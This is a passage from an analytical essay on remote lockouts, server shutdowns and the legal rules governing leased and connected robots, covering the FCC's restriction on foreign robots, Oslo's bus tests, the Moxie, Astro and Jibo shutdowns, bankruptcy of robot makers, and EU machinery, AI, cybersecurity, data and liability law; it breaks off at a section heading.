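China's Foreign Ministry called the restriction protectionism and accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. The design of the listing partly supports the charge of protectionism. A cost test on components reveals little about whether a robot is secure, and a pledge to build a factory in Texas wouldn't fix a Bluetooth flaw. The restriction also applies to robots from Canada, Japan and other allies. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, from a think tank that welcomed the listing, describes it as mainly a security measure but acknowledges "its force as industrial policy".

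In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), robotics adviser Robert Little gives a security reason for restricting more than individual companies. He says the Chinese government has authority over every company operating in China, so excluding only Unitree would leave the same risk with its competitors. This is a reasonable argument for restricting Chinese robots, but it doesn't explain why a robot from Japan needs the same restrictions, unless the aim is also to move production to the United States.

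Several American robot makers had an interest in the outcome. Evan Beard, the head of Standard Bots, said his company had urged the White House and Congress to take such action. Boston Dynamics' Brendan Schulman praised the decision in the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions. In *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (Shelton, 2026), Agility's chairman warned senators about a Chinese humanoid that had a remote-takeover flaw and sent data to a distant server. He also noted that it cost less than $20,000. Agility's Digit v5 will cost about ten times as much, though it does heavier work. Agility's commercial motive is a reason to check such claims, but researchers with no stake in the company had documented the flaws.

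Keeping cheap robots out could also hurt American customers and researchers. Georg Stieler, another adviser quoted by Demaitre, expects startups to lose access to future low-cost Chinese platforms before comparable Western ones exist. He points out that years of restrictions on the Chinese drone company DJI have not produced a competitive American maker of consumer drones.

The listing also doesn't restrict remote access to robots made in the United States. A maker in Oregon can watch, update and lock its machines just as a maker in Hangzhou can, and it is subject to the American government's authority. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help it get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether a maker must produce and sign such an update.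 A German hospital that rents an American robot therefore can't be sure whether an American court could force the maker to change the robot's software.

The Chinese government faces fewer constraints than the United States government in giving orders to manufacturers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese company would find it much harder to fight a government order in public, as Apple did in the United States. But the tractors stolen in Ukraine and then disabled remotely were an American brand, and most people approved of that lockout because Russian troops had stolen them. A country that fears foreign control of its machines could apply the same reasoning to American robots.

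The component test barely addresses remote manufacturer control, because its result does not depend on who holds the update key. A foreign-owned company could build a qualifying robot in the United States and control its software from abroad, unless another rule stopped it. An American company that designs and updates its robots in the United States but builds them in Canada would need a Conditional Approval. By contrast, the European Union's cybersecurity duties apply to connected products wherever they are made.

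### What Oslo did about its Chinese buses

Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested its buses because of a similar fear. In 2025 it took a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere, and examined how each communicated.

Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and fault diagnosis. This included access to the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile phone network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send video to Yutong. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Ruter did not report that Yutong had misused its access. Yutong said it used vehicle data, stored in Frankfurt, only for maintenance and improvement.

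This was maintenance access that reached a critical system, in the terms used for Unitree's robots. Ruter kept the buses and set out to control their connection. It found that removing the SIM card would take a bus offline. It also announced stricter security requirements for future purchases, work on firewalls that would keep control in local hands, and a way to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached a bus. The Danish transport company Movia, which also runs Yutong buses, stressed that any vehicle with connected electronics has this weakness, wherever it was made.

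Ruter's approach restricts the maker's access, so it would work equally well on an American or European machine. However, a delay that gives the operator time to catch a malicious update also holds back urgent repairs, and inspection helps only if the operator can read what the maker has sent. Removing the SIM card blocks repairs completely. A company that rents robots may not have this choice, because some contracts, such as Intrinsic's, require regular check-ins.

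## Moxie, Astro and Jibo: robots that stopped when their makers did

A robot that needs its maker's servers stops working when the maker closes or drops the product, even if the customer has paid every bill and nobody has decided to lock it. This has happened to robots that people bought, and it could happen to robots that a business rents from a young company. Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026) counts at least 29 Chinese robotics companies that have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since 2025.

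### Three shutdowns

Moxie was a small blue robot that the American company Embodied designed to teach children social skills, such as taking turns. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told owners that all warranties would end and that anyone who had bought a Moxie on credit should contact the lender about remaining payments. The terms of service let Embodied end the service at any time without notice, so the company described its warning as a courtesy.

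Amazon launched Astro for Business, a wheeled security robot with a periscope camera, in November 2023. In July 2024 it decided to end the product and concentrate on the home version, although it had plenty of money. Customers could not convert their robots into home Astros, GeekWire reports, and Amazon encouraged them to recycle the machines.

Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, reached its first backers in September 2017. According to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, the company sold its technology to the investment firm SQN Venture Partners in November 2018. The following March, the robots played their owners a farewell message saying the servers would soon close. Almost three months later, the robots still worked much as before, but The Verge Today's *Jibo death server update social robot mourning* found owners had heard nothing more from the company or from SQN.

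| Robot | Price | Notice | What stopped | What users received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moxie | $799 | "Within days" | All interactive and learning functions | No refund; a letter to help parents explain the closure; later, free replacement software |
| Astro for Business | From $2,350, plus up to $179 a month | About 12 weeks | The whole robot | Full refund of the robot and unused fees, plus a $300 credit |
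| Jibo | $899 | "Soon", with no date | Functions that used the servers, probably including answering questions | A farewell message |

Amazon refunded its customers because it could afford to. Embodied could promise only that, if someone bought the company or its assets, it would try to prioritise refunds for purchases made in the previous 30 days.

### Why some robots fail at once

Moxie's speech came from large language models running on remote servers, as Aftermath explains. Without those servers, the robot's microphone, motors and speaker still worked, but it could not answer a child.

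A robot that computes on board can keep working after its maker fails. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, told owners that their vacuums should still work. A Roomba steers with its own sensors and processor, and its owner can start it with a button. This is an imperfect test, though, because iRobot's main manufacturer and lender agreed to take over the company, so its servers did not suddenly shut down.

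On-board computing won't keep a robot working after its maker closes if the robot also needs regular permission from the maker's server. It will lock once its last permission and any grace period run out. Even Spot, which can work without a network, could lose some functions if nobody was left to renew its licence. A customer therefore needs to know where the robot does its computing and whose permission it needs.

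### The software that kept some Moxies running

Embodied's first notice told owners that Moxie's cloud services could not be replicated locally. Within weeks, the company was offering a partial replacement called OpenMoxie, a program that runs on the owner's computer and does some of the work of Embodied's servers. An owner had to do three things:

1. Connect Moxie to Wi-Fi and install Embodied's last update, version 24.10.803, while the company could still deliver it.
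2. Install OpenMoxie on a computer at home.
3. Connect the robot to that computer instead of Embodied's servers.

Much of Moxie's material still worked, including its daily missions and reading exercises. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's page, lists some newer activities, such as Ocean Explorer, as exceptions.

Owners could hardly have done this without Embodied's help. The case study *Embodied*, by Moxie supplier Lantronix, lists verified boot and secure updates among the robot's security requirements. Verified boot, which resembles Spot's start-up checks, protects a child's robot from intruders, but it also makes it hard for an owner to connect the robot to a different server. Embodied had to write an update that allowed the change and send it out before its servers closed, a closure Robots-Blog dates to 30 January 2025. A Moxie that stayed switched off that month would have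 missed the update.

The replacement also came without customer support, and the *OpenMoxie Release* notice referred owners with questions to a Reddit group. Fan Yang, Renkai Ma and colleagues, who studied reactions to the closure, dismiss OpenMoxie as damage control because most families would struggle to install it. That seems harsh, since Embodied was running out of money and its terms did not require it to offer a replacement. But the owners were relying on the company's goodwill, and a company that closed overnight could not have offered them even OpenMoxie.

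### Whom people held responsible

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, asked 72 American adults who was responsible for the children's distress. The participants came from an online research platform, not from Moxie families. They watched a four-minute video of children reacting to the shutdown, then answered open-ended questions.

Participants most often blamed the company, usually for poor financial planning or for designing a robot that couldn't work without its servers. Some blamed parents for letting children become so attached, and others blamed the developers, the marketing or the government. Democrats tended to stress the company's failures and Republicans the parents' duties, but with only 14 Democrats and 16 Republicans in the sample, this is weak evidence of a wider political divide.

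Participants split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue, and many were unsure. The level of opposition is striking because the survey was likely to encourage support. Participants had just watched children in distress, and the question described a child with "a strong emotional bond" to the robot. Some opponents thought the attachment was unhealthy, but the most common objection was practical, with one participant asking, "Who is funding the operation of this network?"

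### When the maker of a rented robot goes bankrupt

If a maker that owns its rented robots goes bankrupt in the United States, the robots become part of the property available to pay its creditors. A trustee, or the company's managers if it is reorganising, decides whether to keep each lease and perform it, transfer it to a buyer who will perform it, or reject it. In a liquidation, the law treats an equipment lease as rejected if the trustee does nothing for 60 days, unless the court allows more time.

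Rejection does not automatically let the trustee take the robot back. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court held that rejection breaches the contract but does not cancel rights the customer already has. The Court gave the example of a dealer that leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it every month. If the dealer goes bankrupt and rejects the lease, the firm can keep the photocopier for the rest of the term as long as it pays, but it can't make the dealer service it.

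A robot like Moxie stops working on the day its server shuts down, unlike a photocopier, which can run for months without a service visit. The customer's right to keep such a robot after the contract is rejected in bankruptcy would be worth very little, because nobody has to keep the servers on. The customer can claim damages, but must share whatever is left with the other unsecured creditors. Even the right to keep the machine is doubtful if the contract is for services and gives the customer no right to a particular robot, which is how Agility accounts for its Digit rentals.

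The customer may also find it hard to end the lease. The Spot lease lets a customer cancel if Boston Dynamics becomes insolvent, but American bankruptcy law generally makes such clauses unenforceable once a bankruptcy case begins. A customer whose robots still work may therefore have to keep paying rent until the trustee decides.

### Paying rent on a dead robot

Renting can protect customers from much of the loss, because they haven't paid for the whole machine. Suppose a maker charges Digit's prices and closes after one year. A buyer would have spent $256,000 on the robot, deployment and a year of software and maintenance, while a renter would have spent $127,000 and would owe nothing more if the rental contract ended with the service.

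The renter can lose much more if a separate leasing firm owns the robot. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a business that leases equipment through a finance company usually has to keep paying once it has accepted the goods, even if the supplier later fails. On a three-year lease at the same price, the renter would still owe $204,000 for the last two years. It would spend $331,000 in total for a robot that worked for one year, which is $75,000 more than the buyer spent. The renter may have a warranty claim against the maker, but the maker is bankrupt.

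Thousands of small American businesses faced this problem in 2004, when the telephone company NorVergence went bankrupt. They had signed long rental agreements for a box that was supposed to cut their phone bills. NorVergence had sold many of the agreements to finance companies, which kept demanding the rent after the phone service stopped. State authorities eventually persuaded many of these companies to forgive most of the debt. A robot customer would be safer with a lease that ends the rent when the robot stops working.

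### Aldebaran and Monarch

Aldebaran, the French maker of the humanoid robots Nao and Pepper, went into liquidation in June 2025. According to Eurofound's *Aldebaran, Bankruptcy in France* (2025), two takeover bids were judged unsuitable, and the Chinese company Maxvision bought Aldebaran's equipment and materials at auction for €900,000. An employee representative said that Aldebaran's German shareholder, United Robotics Group, had been unwilling to invest more. United Robotics Group also rents out robots, so a customer can be renting from a company that is still in business while the robot's maker is being liquidated.

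RobotLAB, an American reseller, promised customers "zero disruption" to its servicing of Aldebaran's robots (Francis, 2025, *RobotLAB pledges ‘zero disruption’ to servicing Aldebaran robots despite liquidation of business*). A reseller with trained staff and spare parts can plausibly keep repairing robots, but it would find it much harder to fix a security flaw without the maker's source code and signing keys.

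When Monarch, a Californian maker of self-driving electric tractors, failed, the main worry was its servers. Monarch used an assignment for the benefit of creditors, an alternative to bankruptcy in which a company hands its assets to somebody who sells them to pay its debts. In April 2026 it announced that a large equipment manufacturer had bought its core technology, and Transport Topics' *Caterpillar Buys Autonomous Electric Tractor Firm Monarch* identified the buyer as Caterpillar. A buyer of a failed company's technology doesn't necessarily take on that company's promises to customers.

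Haggerty AgRobotics, a Canadian dealer that had sold some of the tractors, did not know whether Caterpillar would keep Monarch's servers running. It told The Western Producer (*Monarch electric tractor’s future in Canada unclear as Caterpillar takes over*) that it would run its own software on the tractors if the servers went down. This plan was realistic because the dealer had already modified some of the software. A customer whose robot accepts only software signed by its maker would not have this option.

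Le Fil Robotique's *Enchanted Tools, fabricant du robot Mirokaï, entre en liquidation judiciaire* (2026) reports another case, in France, where the maker of the service robot Mirokaï has gone into liquidation and bids for the business are due by 11 December.

### Support periods, reserve funds and escrow

Existing laws mostly deal with security updates, which don't keep a robot's servers running. Since April 2024, British law has required makers of connected consumer products to publish how long they will provide these updates, but it sets no minimum. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It will also require a maker that is closing to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff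 looked up 184 connected products in 2024 and found no stated support period on the makers' websites for 89% of them.

A company with no money can't carry out a five-year duty. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators require makers of companion robots to plan for their own closure before they sell anything, through insurance, money held in escrow or a documented handover. The sums need not be large. If servers cost $5 a month for each robot, a maker with 10,000 robots would need $600,000 to run them for another year, or $60 per robot. An independent trustee would have to hold the money, because creditors could claim money in the maker's own account.

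Software escrow works in a similar way. The maker deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to customers if the maker goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. American bankruptcy law lets a customer with a software licence keep using the software and enforce a related escrow agreement, though the customer can't make the bankrupt company maintain the code. For a robot, the deposit would also need to include the server software, instructions for building all the programs, and some way to sign updates, since a robot that accepts only signed software would reject any version the customer built without it.

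The third remedy is a final update that lets the robot work without the maker. Several participants in the Moxie study proposed this. Yang and colleagues recommend designing robots to have all their functions when online, fewer on a local network and a basic set with no connection.

### The case against an offline release

Makers have good reasons to resist these duties. A failing company doesn't have the engineering time to build an offline version, so the maker would have to build it before launch. A processor powerful enough to run a language model on board would make each robot more expensive. The maker may also have no right to publish the parts of the software it licenses from others.

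Security is a harder problem. If a maker that was shutting down published its signing key, anyone could write harmful software that every robot of that model would accept. A safer final update would let each owner approve a new key by pressing a button on the robot, so that an intruder could not take over the whole fleet remotely. But somebody would still have to fix flaws that researchers found later. Unfixed flaws may be an acceptable risk in a robot vacuum, but a heavy humanoid working near people might be better retired. Its customer would then need a refund or an end to the rent, as Amazon's customers received, more than the software.

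Creditors may object too. The technology is often the most valuable thing a failed robot company owns, and both Jibo's and Monarch's found buyers. Giving the code to customers could lower what a buyer would pay for it, so a trustee whose job is to raise money for creditors has a reason to refuse. Customers who want the code, or a last update, need a binding right to it before the company gets into financial trouble.

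## European Union law: who must be able to stop a robot, and who answers for it

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a maker delivers a humanoid robot to a warehouse in Rotterdam. The warehouse company rents the robot for three years, while the maker still owns it and can update it remotely. European Union (EU) law requires the maker to build in a way to stop the robot, to correct it if it proves unsafe, and to compensate people for some injuries caused by faults that arise after delivery. None of the laws below gives the maker a right to lock the robot because the customer is behind on rent.

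Several of these laws take effect between 2025 and 2028, so the delivery date matters a great deal.

| Law | Does it cover this robot? | When the rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, rules for AI in machines | No, but later robots should get similar rules through the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, rules for AI that manages workers | Only if the robot's AI does this and its design changes significantly after the start date | 2 December 2027 |
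| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Yes | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design and updates | Only after a substantial modification made on or after the start date | 11 December 2027 |
| Data Act | Yes | 12 September 2025 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Yes | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

### Stops on the robot and a supervisor at a distance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, contains most of the safety rules that apply to this robot when it arrives. It covers any commercial supply of a machine, including rental. The robot needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop. It normally also needs an emergency stop that works at all times in every operating mode and acts as fast as possible without creating additional risks. Releasing the emergency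 stop must not restart the robot.

These rules can conflict for a humanoid. After a normal stop, it has to cut the power to its motors, but neither its moving parts nor anything it is holding may fall. It can meet both requirements by putting down its load and sitting before it cuts the power, though an emergency may leave no time for that. Where current technology can't fully meet an objective, the Regulation requires designers to come as close as possible. A maker could perhaps defend a humanoid that sometimes falls during an emergency stop, if the maker could show that no better design was available.

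The ban on falling loads also applies when the network fails. A maker may design the robot to stop after a missed check-in, but the stop must not endanger anyone.

A mobile robot that ensures its own safety without an operator's constant attention counts as autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and give orders from a distance. The supervisor may only order the robot to stop, start or move to a safe position, and only while able to see where it is moving and working, directly or through cameras. To steer the robot's arms through a difficult task, an employee of the maker would need a separate remote-control mode. In that mode, the robot must stop automatically if it loses the operator's signal for too long.

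The robot must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. A similar rule for cars might have kept a Waymo in Austin from passing a school bus after a remote employee gave it a wrong answer.

The Regulation does not specify whether the supervisor works for the customer or the maker, but the robot must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. If the maker includes supervision in the rent, it can therefore stop the robot by ending that service, and an outage in its control room could idle every robot it supervises. A warehouse that supervises its own robots avoids both problems but has to train and pay somebody to do it.

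### Protection against tampering, and the duty to correct

The maker must protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption. The robot must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not, including the maker's own updates. A log of these interventions and of each new version of the safety software must remain available for five years.

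These records could help expose a hidden lock like the one researchers reported in Newag's trains, but the Regulation reserves the log for the authorities, who can also demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. A customer could see that the safety software had changed, but not what the change did.

A customer who replaces the maker's software risks taking on the maker's legal duties for the machine. These duties apply to anyone who makes a substantial modification, which is roughly a change the maker did not plan that creates or increases a danger and calls for new protective measures.

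A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robot breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and tell the authorities if there is a risk. The Machinery Regulation defines a recall as getting the product back from the user and does not mention disabling it remotely. A temporary software block could still count as a correction while engineers prepare a repair.

### The customer's stop and the maker's stop

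The EU's AI Act is more explicit about disabling machines. For high-risk AI, a legal category with extra duties, it gives two different parties the power to stop a system. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. These people act for the "deployer", the business that uses the system, which here is the warehouse. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may create a risk, *Article 26* requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

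The second power belongs to the "provider", normally the maker. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The definition of a recall in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes disabling the system where it is, so a recall doesn't require returning the system to the provider.

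If the robot starts to swing its arm at head height, a shift manager can press the stop button at once, without knowing the cause or whether anyone has broken the law. The maker then investigates and may find that every robot of the model has the same fault, in which case it has to act for all its customers. A remote stop that only the maker could use would not satisfy Article 14, and the maker must still correct the fault even though the manager has a stop button.

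### What the 2026 amendments changed

Neither article applies directly to the Rotterdam robot as a machine. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the AI Act's main rules for high-risk products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the parts of the Act that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines: the article that classifies it, a new article on real-world testing, and the closing provisions. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

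The Commission must carry over Article 14 and the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but it does not have to carry over Article 20. By 2028, machinery law should therefore contain a version of the rule on the overseer's stop button written for AI, but it may never contain the maker's explicit duty to disable a machine. This may make little difference in practice, because the maker already has to correct or recall an unsafe machine.

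Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* criticises the change, arguing that AI now does safety work that people or mechanical guards used to do, so an AI failure can injure or kill a worker. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

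The delay makes little difference to the Rotterdam robot, since the AI Act's original timetable would have applied these rules to machines from August 2027, after the robot's delivery. It matters more for new models that reach the market between August 2027 and August 2028. From August 2028, protection depends on the Commission's text.

The AI Act could still apply to the robot if it is used to manage workers. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the high-risk uses include employment. This covers AI that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. If the robot's software gave the lightest boxes to the slowest packers, the high-risk rules could apply to it from 2 December 2027. Failure First's *Regulatory Compliance and Risk Mitigation* argues that tracking people's movements for safety often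 overlaps with monitoring their performance. That seems too broad, because a camera that stops the robot when somebody comes close does not evaluate anyone's work, although its recordings could later be used to do so.

Cuatrecasas explains that if one unit of a model was lawfully on the market before the rules' start date, other units of that model are exempt until the maker significantly changes the design. The Rotterdam robot would therefore be exempt at first. A maker that updates its robots every month may struggle to tell when its changes have become significant enough to end the exemption, and it has a reason to postpone larger improvements.

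### Locking the robot over unpaid rent

An overdue invoice does not make a robot unsafe or non-compliant, so Article 20 gives the maker no ground to disable it. Article 14 concerns the customer's overseers and gives the maker no power. Neither article forbids a lockout for debt, but the right to impose one has to come from the contract and national law, since the EU has no general equivalent of the American rule that lets a lessor disable business equipment after a default.

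That right can be uncertain under German law. A bank that rented out batteries for electric cars had a standard term that let it block recharging remotely after it terminated a contract. The Federal Court of Justice struck down the term in October 2022. An owner normally has to sue to stop an unwilling customer from using its property, but under this term the customer had to go to court to get the car moving again. The customers were consumers who owned the rest of the car, so a court might be more lenient about a robot rented to a warehouse. But German courts also review standard terms between businesses for fairness, so a maker that relied on a lockout clause there would be taking a risk.

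Even where a lockout is lawful, the Machinery Regulation affects how it must work. If a billing system locked the robot while it was holding a heavy box, the maker could breach the rule on falling loads even though the customer owed the money.

### Security flaws and updates

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected products. Its reporting duties already apply, including to products already on the market when the duties began. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its robot, or that a severe incident has affected the robot's security, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. These deadlines do not apply to a flaw that a researcher has demonstrated but no attacker has used.

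The duties on design and updates begin nine months after the Rotterdam delivery. Makers will then have to supply security updates, free in most cases, and separately from new features where technically feasible. This separation helps renters, who could accept a security repair without also accepting a new restriction. Where automatic updates suit the product, the maker must turn them on by default but let the user postpone them or easily opt out.

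The Act gives the warehouse no right to these updates unless someone substantially modifies the robot after 11 December 2027. An identical robot delivered in January 2028 would come with them. A customer who signs earlier could ask for the same terms in the contract.

The Act also treats the maker's remote computing as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions. A check-in server whose failure stops the robot would probably count, so for later robots the maker would have to secure the server too.

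### The renter's right to data

The Data Act gives the user of a connected product access to the data it generates, and a business that rents a robot counts as a user. The maker must provide, free of charge, the data it can readily obtain, and must do so in real time where relevant and technically feasible. The warehouse can have the maker send the data to someone else, such as an independent repairer. Before the warehouse signs, the lessor must explain what data the robot will produce and how to get it. Most makers with fewer than 50 staff are exempt from the duty to share.

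This access could help a customer dispute a lockout. If the maker attributed the lockout to a series of collisions, the warehouse could ask for the sensor readings and fault codes from those days. It would have no right to the conclusions the maker drew from its own analysis of them, and the maker can take steps to protect trade secrets.

The maker may use the robot's non-personal data only if its contract with the customer allows this. It may not use the data to learn about the customer's finances or production methods in ways that could weaken the customer's market position. In Europe, a clause like the one in the Spot lease, which lets the maker use performance data forever, would have to respect that limit.

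Under the Data Act, some unfair terms do not bind a business that tried but failed to negotiate them. For example, a maker can't exclude its liability for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. But this protection covers only terms about data, including remedies for breaching data-related duties. The warehouse could use it to challenge a clause that cut off its data whenever the rent was late, but probably not a clause that let the maker lock the robot. White & Case reported that amendments to the Act were still under negotiation after the AI changes took effect, so these rights may change during the rental.

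### Liability for a robot that the maker still controls

Under the old product liability rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new Product Liability Directive removes that defence when the defect comes from something still under the maker's control, including the product's software, an online service the product depends on, or the lack of an update needed to keep it safe. A maker that can supply updates counts as in control even if it supplies none.

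Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was negligent. Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026), which deals with surgical robots, adds that the Directive expressly treats software as a product and that a maker can face a claim even if it complies with the AI Act.

If an update in 2029 causes the Rotterdam robot to misjudge distances and break a worker's wrist, the maker can't defend itself by showing that the robot was sound in March 2027. The maker could also be liable if it had sent no update and left a dangerous flaw unrepaired. It would have a much better defence if it had supplied a repair that the warehouse failed to install.

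A maker could avoid much of this later liability by giving up its ability to update the robot. But it would then be unable to repair defects present at delivery, for which it remains liable, and the Cyber Resilience Act will generally require it to supply security updates for robots delivered from December 2027. Most makers will therefore keep control, and the Directive gives them a financial reason to use it. A maker can better prevent accidents if it installs the updates itself, but leaving this to the customer may give it a defence when an accident happens.

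The Directive protects an injured worker much better than it protects the warehouse operator. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover business downtime or property used exclusively for professional purposes. The maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the worker, but it can often use one to make the operator bear the cost of idle robots.

This difference can distort a decision about stopping a fleet. Suppose 1,000 robots share a fault. Each day there is a one-in-100 chance that a robot somewhere in the fleet injures somebody, and the maker would have to pay €500,000 for the injury, so its expected liability is €5,000 a day. Stopping the fleet costs customers €600 a day per robot, or €600,000 in total. If customers must keep paying rent during the stop, the maker saves €5,000 a day and bears none of their losses. If it has to refund €300 of rent per robot,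 stopping costs it €300,000 a day, and it has a financial reason to let the robots run.

Neither arrangement reliably leads to the right decision, partly because compensation may understate how much an injury matters to the person who suffers it. A maker that knows its robots break the safety rules must correct them whatever the cost, which limits the temptation to do nothing. EU law does much less to discourage a maker from stopping robots too readily. A narrower restriction, like the one Waymo used for flooded roads, might remove most of the danger at a fraction of the cost of stopping the robots.

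### China's draft ethics standard

Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a draft ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026, one of nine mandatory standards it plans for them. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible. Each would also have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it was switched on.

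The draft would require a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. Like the EU's stop button, this control is for people near the robot, but it does not stop the robot from moving. The draft appears to contain no rule on remote shutdown or on what a maker may do remotely. Another planned standard, on "whole-machine management", may cover these.

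## What the cases have in common, how leased robots differ, and which limits have been proposed

In most of these cases, the company that can stop a machine does not pay when it wrongly stops one. The table compares the cases and two sets of rules that deal with the problem differently: India's coming limits on locking phones and the European Union's safety law.

| Case | Who can stop the machine | Grounds | Notice | Is the stopped machine safe? | Who pays for a mistake |
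|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot on lease | The maker, probably, once the customer defaults | Any default | 10 days | Yes if it sits first; it drops if power fails | Mostly the customer, because the lease caps the maker's liability |
| Robotaxis | The company that owns them, or a lost connection | Defects, floods, outages | None | Not in a traffic lane | The company loses fares; other road users lose time |
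| Cars bought on credit (USASF) | The lender | One missed payment | Four days of beeps | Yes, but the driver may be stranded | The borrower, unless a court awards damages and the lender can pay |
| Ugandan solar systems | The lender | A missed instalment | None after the due date | Yes | The household, which loses its light |
| Phones bought on credit in India, from 2027 | The bank | A loan over 30 days late | 30 days | Yes, and emergency calls still work | The bank, by the hour, up to the size of the loan |
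| Deere tractors | Deere, and possibly its dealers | Theft; built-in limits also respond to faults | None required | Usually | The farmer |
| Da Vinci instruments | A counter that Intuitive sets | Usually ten uses | Known at purchase | Yes, if a spare is ready | The hospital |
| Newag trains | Hidden conditions in the software, according to researchers; Newag denies this | Entering a rival's workshop, among others | None | Yes | The operator and the workshop |
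| Unitree robots | Unitree, and intruders who exploit its flaws | Anything the intruder wants | None | A humanoid may fall | The customer |
| Moxie | Nobody; the servers close | The maker runs out of money | Days | Yes | The owners |
| EU safety law | Staff on site, and the maker | Danger, or a breach of the safety rules | None in an emergency | It has to be | The maker for injuries, often the customer for lost work |

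Robotaxi companies lose fares when they stop a car without good reason, and Indian banks will soon owe compensation. The other companies have much less incentive to check that they have good reason before they stop a machine.

The grounds also differ in urgency. A dangerous defect can injure someone today, but waiting a week would not have made any of these debts much harder to collect. Yet USASF disabled cars on the fifth day, and some robot contracts don't require any notice.

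In several cases, a machine stopped because a billing record was wrong, a connection failed, a counter reached zero or a server closed, although nobody had decided to stop that particular machine. Rules that cover only a maker's deliberate decisions would not apply to these stops, so the design of the robot matters as much as the terms of the lease.

Leased robots combine problems that mostly occur separately in the other cases. A robotaxi company also owns its machines, but it has no customer whose business stops when the machines do. A car is parked when a lender disables it, while a leased robot may be carrying a load past a worker when it is shut off. But a business that rents robots has a better chance of negotiating the terms than a used-car buyer, and the maker can usually collect its robot if the customer stops paying.

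### The maker owns the robot but not the warehouse

The simplest argument for remote control is that the manufacturer owns the robot. A company that leases a $150,000 machine to a customer reasonably wants to know where it is, maintain it and get it back if the customer stops paying. The company may also have to compensate people the robot injures, so it needs some way to prevent injuries.

But an owner who rents something out gives up some control over it for an agreed time. A landlord can't simply change a tenant's locks. The Connecticut General Statutes, for example, require written notice at least three days before the tenant has to leave. The American self-help rule for leased business equipment gives owners more freedom, but they can use it only after a default and without a breach of the peace.

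Owning the robot also gives the maker no rights over the customer's building or staff. A repossession agent has to enter the building, but the maker can lock the robot remotely. Crootof (2019), in *The Internet of Torts*, recalls a thought experiment by the legal scholar Julie Cohen, in which a repossession team can "beam" a disputed object out of a living room. Cohen argues that it would be hard to deny that an intrusion had occurred, even though nobody broke in. The comparison is weaker for a warehouse, which has less claim to privacy than a home. But a lockout is worse in one respect, because the locked robot is still there and may be blocking an aisle.

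Limited evidence suggests that people mind outside control of a robot more than they mind the robot acting by itself. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine four versions of a household robot and rate how much control they would feel on a five-point scale. Ratings fell by about 0.9 points if the robot acted on its own using a program the user had taught it, and by about 2 points if a stranger steered it. A robot that acted on its own using the manufacturer's program scored about as low as the one steered by a stranger. The sample was small, everyone in it was under 35, and nobody had lived with the robot. The survey asked about steering and programming, so it is only indirect evidence about lockouts.

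Ownership is therefore a good reason to let the maker repair dangerous faults and recover its property, but not to let it do so whenever and however it chooses.

### Consent and the hold-up problem

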